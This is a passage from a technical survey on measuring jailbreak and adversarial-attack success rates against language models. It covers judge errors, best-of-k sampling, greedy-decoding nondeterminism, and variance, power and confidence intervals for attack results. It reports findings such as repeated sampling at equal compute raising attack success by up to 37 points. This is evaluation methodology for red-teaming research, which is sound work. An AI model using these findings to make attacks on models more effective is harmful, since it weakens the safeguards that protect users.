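A judge can also make equally safe models look different. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected single-response ASR is then

$$E[\text{ASR}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of each model's responses. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. An experimenter who has estimated both error rates on human-labelled responses can solve the equation for the true rate:

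$$\alpha=\frac{E[\text{ASR}]-f}{t-f}.$$

The corrected rate is then 50% for both models, since (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 both equal 0.50. The correction requires separate labelled responses from each model and each attack, because an attack that confuses a model may cause more false alarms.

Results from real judges have differed by more than this. In one published comparison, an attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

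Repeated sampling makes a judge's false alarms much more damaging. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. The single-response ASR is 1%, which is a tolerable error, but the best-of-49 ASR is 1 − 0.99<sup>49</sup>, or 39%. The increase is smaller if the judge's errors keep falling on the same few requests, but an experimenter can't assume that they do.

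This matters for the rise in best-of-49 ASR at high temperatures, because Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge in that part of their argument. Their classifier came from the original study by Huang and colleagues, who noticed it flagging responses that contained only special markers and filtered those responses out. Very high temperatures produce a lot of incoherent text, on which a small classifier may well make other errors, so part of the rise could be false positives. The arithmetic of repeated attempts is sound regardless, but determining how much of the rise is real would require human labels on a sample of the high-temperature successes.

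### Repeated sampling at equal compute

A best-of-50 ASR can never be lower than the ASR of one of the same 50 responses, so a higher number is not a finding in itself. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether repeated sampling is a good use of an attacker's computing budget. The usual experiment uses almost all of the budget to search for a better prompt, then generates one greedy response. They moved part of the budget from the search to generating more responses at a temperature of 0.7.

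The experiments used 100 harmful requests and four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two older Llama models with extra protection. At equal compute, sampling raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 37 percentage points. That was the largest gain among combinations of five attacks and four models, so experimenters shouldn't expect it in general. Sampling helped because one step of an attack's search took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as generating one more response of 256 tokens. An attacker who skips a few search steps can therefore generate hundreds of extra responses with the same compute.

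This comparison still sets a best-of-k ASR against a single-response ASR, but it meets the first condition of Chouldechova and colleagues for an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success. For that attacker, both ASRs estimate the chance of success within a given budget. The budget formula leaves out the work of judging the responses, so an attacker who can't easily recognize a success would gain less.

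Beyer and colleagues also sampled responses to requests without an attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, 50 responses per request gave an ASR of 46%, and 1,000 gave 65%. GCG with 50 responses reached 79%, which is 33 points higher than 50 responses without the attack. The attack's effect would look much larger if it were compared with a single plain response.

In the same test without an attack, the ASR peaked near temperature 1.0 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues had found a high ASR at temperature 2.0 on an older Llama model. The difference in models may explain the discrepancy, but Beyer and colleagues also used a judge designed to raise few false alarms, which fits the suspicion that false alarms contributed to the earlier result.

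Their other main finding is that the order of the models can depend on the number of responses. Here are the success rates under GCG:

| Model | One response | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama with one response per request, but less safe with 50. This may be because Gemma has a small chance of failing on many requests, while Llama fails often on some and very rarely on others. If every request had the average 37% chance of succeeding on Llama, all of them would have succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. But 21% never did, so their chances must have been much lower.

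The reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. With 100 requests, the 17-point gap for one response is 2.7 standard errors if the two models' results are treated as independent, but the 8-point gap in the other direction is only 1.5. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because both models received the same requests. The order didn't reverse in a second version of the attack, which used a different search objective. Gemma had the lower ASR both for one response (6% against 29%) and for 50 (79% against 84%). But the gap shrank from 23 points to 5, so testing one response per request would exaggerate Gemma's advantage against an attacker who can keep trying.

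### How many responses?

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, recommend a much smaller number, about three responses per prompt, as a practical balance between coverage and cost. They generated one to five responses per prompt and counted a success if any response was harmful. They found that a single response understates a model's vulnerability, and that most of the increase in measured vulnerability came by about three responses.

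The evidence for sampling three responses per prompt is weak. The experiment used small models, including distilgpt2, and judged responses with simple rules. Three responses per prompt produced only 16 successes for distilgpt2 and four for Gemma. The experiment also stopped at five responses, so it can't show what the sixth to the fiftieth would have added.

Some flattening is also inevitable. The response after the first $k$ adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the chance of success, which shrinks with every step whatever the model is like. How soon the curve levels off depends on $p$:

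| Success probability per response | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 63% |

Three responses are nearly enough when success is common, but when it is rare, the chance of finding one at first grows almost in proportion to the number of responses, so stopping at three misses most of what 49 would find. Luo and Gowda observe that harmful responses become rare in models with stronger safety training, so three responses would be least adequate for those models. Beyer and colleagues found that an attacker who only wanted to match the usual single greedy response did so most efficiently with 100 to 200 responses.

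Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 attacks and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models. They sampled ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and a judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Most prompts received the same score all ten times. For about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

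One response gives the same score as ten for that majority, but for the one in five, the verdict from a single response depends mostly on luck. The fraction with a full range would grow with more responses, because a prompt that succeeds only 2% of the time shows both outcomes in 18% of sets of ten and 63% of sets of 49. Some of the differences may also come from the judge, if it doesn't always give the same text the same score.

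Angell and colleagues summarize the ten scores in two ways. The average measures how strong an attack is, and the highest score measures whether it can succeed at all. Suppose one prompt receives nine scores of 0 and one of 1, and another receives ten scores of 0.4. The second has the higher average (0.4 against 0.1), but if the highest score must reach a threshold of 0.5, only the first counts as a success. Which summary to use depends on what the attacker can do, as does the choice between the average and the worst draw of demonstrations. If a service blocks an account after three harmful requests, a best-of-3 ASR is relevant. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can easily make 392 attempts.

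### The case for greedy decoding

Greedy decoding takes less compute than repeated sampling. For 100 requests, it requires 100 responses and 100 verdicts, while a best-of-49 ASR requires 4,900 of each. In a study with ten attacks and five models, greedy decoding requires 5,000 responses and best-of-49 requires 245,000, in addition to the compute for the attacks themselves.

Greedy decoding also applies the same rule to all models. A temperature of 0.7 may make one model's responses vary widely and hardly affect another's, because the effect of temperature depends on how far apart the model's token scores are. If a developer doubled all the scores, every greedy response would stay the same, but sampling at temperature 1 would behave like sampling from the original model at 0.5. The ASR for a single sampled response or the best of k could change even though the model still ranked all tokens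 in the same order.

Greedy decoding also removes most of the apparent successes that sampling produces by chance, even without an attack. With sampling, the experimenter needs several responses to each version of a request to separate chance from the effect of the attack.

The usual objection to greedy decoding is that deployed systems sample their responses. Beyer and colleagues argue that the real risk comes from large numbers of users sampling responses, so testing one greedy response per request makes a model look more robust than it is. If a model gives a harmful response to a request one time in 1,000, and people send that request 10,000 times, about ten of the responses will be harmful, yet a greedy test would normally record a success rate of zero.

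This reply is convincing for claims about the safety of a deployed system. It is weaker when the question is whether one attack beats another under a fixed rule, or when the system runs at temperature 0. Even then, the ranking may apply only to greedy responses. After a full search in the experiments by Beyer and colleagues, the second version of GCG did worse than the first on all four models with one response, but better on two of them with 50 responses. An experimenter who can't generate many responses for every request could do so for a random subset, to check whether the order of attacks or models changes.

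### Why temperature 0 doesn't always repeat

Chouldechova and colleagues found that greedy decoding can give different responses to the same request on different runs, although in theory the response should always be the same. They saw this in one of their 49 settings, which allowed only the most probable token at each step and was therefore equivalent to greedy decoding. In one pair of responses, the first had "people's behavior" where the second had "people's thoughts and behaviors", and after a few words the two texts were nearly the same again. For some requests the variation changed the verdict, so some of the 49 responses succeeded and others failed. The judge was deterministic, so the different verdicts must have come from differences in the responses.

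Angell and colleagues traced the variation to the output of a standard software library, not to an error in their own code. They suspected the low-precision number format and the way the software spread the model over several graphics processors, but didn't test the two separately. They cite earlier work in which two versions of GPT-4 also gave varying responses at temperature 0.

Rounding can cause this without any random choice. Language models often run in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, for example, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 both times, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Processors usually keep more digits during a long sum, so real differences are smaller, but the result can still depend on the order of addition.

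Batching can change that order. A server processes prompts from many users together, and the software may divide the sums differently for a batch of four prompts than for a batch of 40. A token's score for the same prompt can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, which the user can't see.

Such tiny differences matter only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Rounding won't change their order if their probabilities are 60% and 20%, but it might if they are 30.01% and 29.99%. In bfloat16, two different scores can become exactly equal. Numbers between 16 and 32 are one eighth apart in this format, so scores of 20.03 and 20.05 both round to 20, and the software has to break the tie by some other rule, such as the tokens' positions in the vocabulary.

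A long response has many steps at which the leading tokens could nearly tie. If rounding could swap them at one step in 1,000, a response of 384 tokens would have a 32% chance of containing at least one such step. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the response may differ too. Greedy class selection repeats more reliably because it involves only one choice per query.

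Most changes in the wording of a response don't change the verdict. An experimenter can count the ones that do by running the greedy test twice and comparing the verdicts on each request. If two out of 100 differ, a gap of one or two points between attacks is too small to interpret. Experimenters who run the model on their own hardware can reduce the variation by keeping the processors, software and batches the same, or by using a more precise number format, which takes more memory and time, but they usually can't control any of these with a commercial model.

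Sampled responses are also repeatable, apart from the same rounding errors, if the experimenter saves the random seed. This weakens repeatability as an argument for greedy decoding. The responses and the verdict on each are more useful for checking a published ASR. Other researchers could then apply a different judge or calculate the ASR for a smaller $k$ without running the model again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to generate new responses for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

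## How many test inputs and how many seeds a result needs

After choosing the decoding rule and the judge, an experimenter still has to decide how many queries to attack and how many draws of demonstrations to use. The selection of queries and demonstrations adds error to the reported accuracy.

### The variance of an average over queries and draws

Suppose an experimenter runs each of $n$ queries with the same $m$ draws, which gives $nm$ answers. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers query $i$ correctly with draw $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each answer splits into four parts:

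$$Y_{ij}=\mu+q_i+d_j+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the accuracy over all possible queries and draws, $q_i$ is how much easier query $i$ is than the average query, and $d_j$ is how much better draw $j$ is than the average draw. The remainder $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as a draw that happens to help with one particular query, or the randomness of a sampled answer. The average of all the answers is

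$$\bar Y=\mu+\frac1n\sum_i q_i+\frac1m\sum_j d_j+\frac1{nm}\sum_{i,j}e_{ij}.$$

If the queries and draws are independent random choices, the three sums are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging $k$ uncorrelated values divides their variance by $k$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}.$$

In an invented example, accuracy is 0.60, the query variance and the remaining variance are 0.12 each, and the standard deviation between draws is 6 points (a variance of 0.0036). The three variances should add up to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, but rounding brings the sum to 0.2436. The table gives each term in squared percentage points.

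| Queries | Draws | Answers | From queries | From draws | Remaining | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 points |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 points |

An experimenter who treats the 500 answers in the first row as independent gets a standard error of √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points, which is less than half the correct figure. The last three rows use the same number of answers. Extra queries help more than extra draws here, but adding some of both helps most. For a fixed number of answers, the standard error is lowest when the ratio of queries to draws is $\sigma_q^2/\sigma_d^2$, or about 33 to 1 in this example. With five draws, the standard error can't fall below 6/√5 = 2.7 points however many queries the experimenter adds.

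*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of this formula, with terms for judges and temperatures. Its simulations show that intervals which ignore such terms become less reliable as the number of questions grows, because the intervals narrow while the ignored error stays the same. With a single draw in the example above, a 95% interval from the binomial formula would contain the true accuracy 78% of the time with 100 queries and 38% with 1,000. In Messing's test of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. For free-text attacks, adding a second judge may therefore reduce error more than sending more requests.

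The mistake of counting every answer as independent occurs in attack research. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) calculate their intervals for the attack success rate (ASR) from 5,000 pairs of request and attack seed, which they describe as 1,000 requests with five seeds each. Elsewhere they mention a test set of only ten requests. At an ASR of 50%, 5,000 independent results give an interval of 49 to 51%. If there were ten requests and each always succeeded or always failed across seeds, the interval would be 24 to 76%, regardless of the number of seeds.

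The 2.2 points would be correct if the experimenter used 500 different queries and gave each its own draw, because a good or bad draw would then affect only one answer. Wang (2025) makes a related point in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that a training seed affects all questions together, while the randomness in sampled answers is separate for each question. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to prompt changes, likewise treats its changes as specific to each test item. Separate draws give the most precise estimate of an average from 500 answers. But each draw then has only one answer, so the experimenter can't report the worst draw's score or how much the draws differ.

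### Estimating the error from the answers

An experimenter doesn't know the three variances in advance but can estimate them from the table of answers. Let $s_q^2$ be the variance of the $n$ query averages, $s_d^2$ the variance of the $m$ draw averages, and $s_e^2$ the variance of what is left after subtracting both effects. Then

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{s_q^2}{n}+\frac{s_d^2}{m}-\frac{s_e^2}{nm}.$$

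The subtraction is needed because the first two terms each include the remaining variance once. In the example with 100 queries and five draws, those two terms would be 14.4 and 9.6 squared points, and 14.4 + 9.6 − 2.4 gives the same 21.6 as before.

Many papers report only the accuracy and the standard deviation between draws, which would be about 6.9 points here. Dividing that deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 3.1 points, which leaves out the variation from the choice of queries. A reader who knows the number of queries can add the binomial variance to get √(24 + 9.6) = 5.8 points, which is too high but safe as an upper estimate.

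The ASR takes one more step because the number of originally correct answers varies between draws. Let $\bar c$ be the clean accuracy over all queries and draws. The experimenter replaces each entry in the table with $(1-\text{ASR})/\bar c$ if the attack turned a correct answer wrong, $-\text{ASR}/\bar c$ if a correct answer stayed correct, and 0 if the answer was already wrong before the attack. The formula above then gives the approximate standard error of the ASR.

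The terms to include in the standard error depend on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error is 3.1 points for a claim about the same 100 queries with new draws, because the query term drops out, and 4.6 points for a claim about how well an attack works on reviews in general.

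### When repeated runs help

Running the same prompt again reduces only the part of the remaining variance that comes from random sampling. With greedy class selection, that part is practically zero, so repeated runs add almost no precision.

Repeating runs can add little precision even when answers are sampled. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's uncertainty interval by only 14%. Treating the 495 runs as independent made the interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacently ranked models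 were indistinguishable.

Wang sees more value in repetition. In his comparisons of two models, sampling answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question made small differences much easier to detect. The two results are compatible because comparing models on the same questions cancels much of the variation in difficulty, which leaves sampling as a larger share of the error. Temperature also matters. On one programming benchmark, Wang found that the choice of questions added more noise at a temperature of 0.2, while sampling added more at 0.8. Repeats are thus most useful for comparing two attacks on free-text responses at an ordinary temperature, and least useful for estimating one model's accuracy at a low temperature.

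### What the calls cost

The number of model calls for one entry in a results table is

$$\text{queries}\times\text{draws}\times\text{model calls per attack}.$$

For an attack like advICL on eight demonstrations of 20 words each, deleting each word once takes 160 calls, and trying four changes to each word takes up to 640 more. The estimates assume that every attack uses all 800 calls and that the hardware handles 20 calls per second. The last column is for 36 entries, the number of combinations of model, dataset and number of demonstrations in the main advICL table.

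| Queries × draws | Model calls per entry | Time per entry | Time for 36 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 5 | 400,000 | 5.6 hours | 8 days |
| 500 × 5 | 2,000,000 | 28 hours | 42 days |
| 100 × 25 | 2,000,000 | 28 hours | 42 days |

The second design takes over a month more computing than the first and reduces the standard error from 4.6 to 3.2 points, so most experimenters would reasonably choose the first. Real attacks need less computing than this when they stop at the first success or skip queries that the model already gets wrong. Attacks on free text can need much more. Best-of-N, for example, tries random alterations of a request until one works. Monteuuis and colleagues allow up to 10,000 altered versions in each run, and every version needs a response and a verdict.

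Measuring clean accuracy takes only one model call per query and draw, so 50 draws on 1,000 queries take 50,000 calls, an eighth as many as the smallest design in the table. The results show how much accuracy varies between draws without an attack, which is a useful but imperfect guide to how many draws to attack.

In few-shot fine-tuning, each draw of training examples also requires a training run, so extra test inputs take comparatively little compute. *FLEX* (2021), a benchmark for few-shot language tasks, chose its design by estimating the compute needed for each few-shot task and each test example, then considering the combinations that fit a given computing budget.

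### Comparing two results on the same queries

Most papers want to know whether one attack, model or defence beats another. Suppose an experimenter attacks a model with and without a defence, on the same 100 queries and with the same draw. These are made-up counts of right and wrong answers under attack:

| | Right with defence | Wrong with defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without defence** | 55 | 5 |
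| **Wrong without defence** | 15 | 25 |

Attacked accuracy is 60% without the defence and 70% with it. If each result came from a different set of 100 queries, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.24/100 + 0.21/100), or 6.7 points, so the 10-point gain would be only 1.5 standard errors.

The 80 queries on which both versions agree say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, uses only the 20 others. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreement,

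$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(15-5)^2}{15+5}=5.0.$$

This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The threshold is approximate, so calculating the probability directly is safer when there are few disagreements. If the defence made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur 4.1% of the time, so the gain is narrowly significant. Pairing reduces the standard error from 6.7 points to 4.4.

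With five draws, it is better to score each combination of query and draw as +1 if only the defended model is right, −1 if only the undefended model is right and 0 otherwise, and apply the formula for the standard error to these scores. The experimenter shouldn't pool the 500 pairs into one such table, because the same queries and draws appear in it repeatedly.

### Planning for a difference that matters

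A test has high power if it usually detects a real difference. If the true rates matched the made-up table, an experiment with 100 queries would find a significant result only about 63% of the time. Researchers often aim for at least 80%. For a true difference $\delta$, Miller gives a formula for the number of queries, which with one answer per query and version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2},$$

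where $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single query. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. If the two versions disagree on 20% of queries, $v$ is $0.20-\delta^2$, and the required numbers are:

| True difference | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 620 |
| 3 points | 1,740 |

In Miller's own example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. He assumes a smaller $v$ of 1/9 because he scores the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. Test splits of 100 queries, which are common in attack research, are therefore large enough to detect big effects but too small to rank attacks that perform similarly.

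The formula doesn't account for variation between draws. If a defence's benefit varies between draws with a standard deviation of 4 points, five draws leave a standard error of 1.8 points from the draws alone, and the experiment would often miss a true benefit of less than 5 points, however many queries it used. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the difference and then calculate how many seeds are needed to detect the smallest improvement worth caring about. For a standard deviation of 4 points and an improvement of 3 points, the same formula gives 14 draws.

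In the reinforcement learning paper *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a difference between two training methods was not significant with five seeds but became clearly significant with ten. The number of seeds should still be fixed in advance, because testing at five and adding five more only when the result isn't significant raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

### Why three to five seeds say little about spread

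The 1.96 in the usual 95% interval assumes that the experimenter knows the true standard deviation. With a few runs, the measured one can be far off, and Student's t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier. For $m$ draws with an average of $\bar y$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, the interval is

$$\bar y\pm t_{m-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is 4.30 for three draws, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The table gives the resulting intervals as multiples of the measured standard deviation, assuming normally distributed results.

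| Draws | t interval | Interval with 1.96 | Plausible range of the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 | ± 1.13 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | ± 1.24 | ± 0.88 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | ± 0.62 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 25 | ± 0.41 | ± 0.39 | 0.78 to 1.4 |

If three draws have a measured standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could be anything from 1 to 13 points. A nominal 95% interval, calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would contain the true average only 81% of the time with three draws and 88% with five. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives the same range for its three training seeds, 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured standard deviation, and reports separate intervals for the seeds and the test items.

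Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends when results within a group are related, have the same weakness. They are too small when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out, and an experiment with five draws has only five groups.

The problem is less severe for the full formula, because 100 queries give a good estimate of the query term. In the invented example, the standard Satterthwaite approximation gives about 18 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.1, so the interval around the 60% accuracy is about ± 10 points.

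### Rates near 0 or 100%

Suppose an attack succeeds on two of 60 originally correct queries. The usual normal interval runs from −1.2% to 7.9%, although a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates would be compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{n\hat p+\tfrac12 z^2\pm z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2}.$$

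*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the Wilson interval because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are near zero. For two successes in 60, the interval runs from 0.9% to 11.4%. For no successes in 60, its upper end is 6.0%, compared with 5.9% for a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated right-or-wrong data and found that the Wilson interval and a similar Bayesian one gave the best balance between width and reliability.

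Researchers disagree about how much the choice of interval method matters. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normal, and considers resampling the data unnecessary in simple cases. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the resulting intervals are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, including tests with related questions and paired comparisons of two models. They deliberately avoid naming a threshold, while Wang accepts the normal approximation above about 100 questions. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found the Wilson interval more reliable than three resampling methods at every sample size, although the difference was slight from 50 cases on.

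The disputed correction is small for success rates in the middle of the range. The 92.5% coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 questions means the interval was about a tenth too narrow, and part of that shortfall comes from simulated accuracies near 0 or 100%. Treating 500 related answers as independent is a larger error, which makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Bowyer and colleagues are clearly right that the correction matters when rates are near 0 or 100%, or when there are very few runs. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, most tasks either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. With three runs per task, the normal interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95%.

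The Wilson interval doesn't correct for related answers either. One remedy is to replace $n$ with the number of independent answers that would give the same standard error. In the invented example this is 0.24/0.00216, or about 111 instead of 500. If an attack fails on all 100 queries with all five draws, the variances can't be estimated. The cautious choice is then $n=100$, which gives an upper limit of 3.7% instead of the 0.8% for $n=500$.

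Even that limit assumes the five draws are typical. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences, calculates that at least six trials must all have the same outcome to rule out a 50% success rate at the 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, an attack that fails with all five draws might still work with up to 52% of possible draws.

### What readers need to recompute the error

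The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row for each combination of query and draw, showing the correct label, the answer without the attack and the answer under attack. For 100 queries and five draws this is only 500 rows, and readers can calculate every standard error in this section from it. Such records also allow resampling by item. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which has test sets of 150 to 198 items, repeatedly resamples the items and keeps all results for an item together, so it doesn't have to assume that results for the same item are independent.

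Without such a table, a paper should state:

- the number of queries, how the experimenter selected them, and whether some are related (for example, several summaries of one article);
- the number of draws, and whether all queries shared each draw or had their own;
- what each seed fixes, and whether the clean and attacked runs used the same draws;
- clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and the number of originally correct answers for every draw;
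- for a comparison, the two counts of disagreement for every draw, or the difference with its paired standard error;
- whether a figure after "±" is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, how the experimenter calculated it, and which source of variation it covers, as the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) also requires;
- whether the claim concerns these queries only or new ones as well;
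- the maximum number of model calls per attack, and when the search stops;
- for free text, the decoding settings, the judge and the number of attempts per request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks, and repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% under a check for refusal phrases but 50% under a language-model judge.
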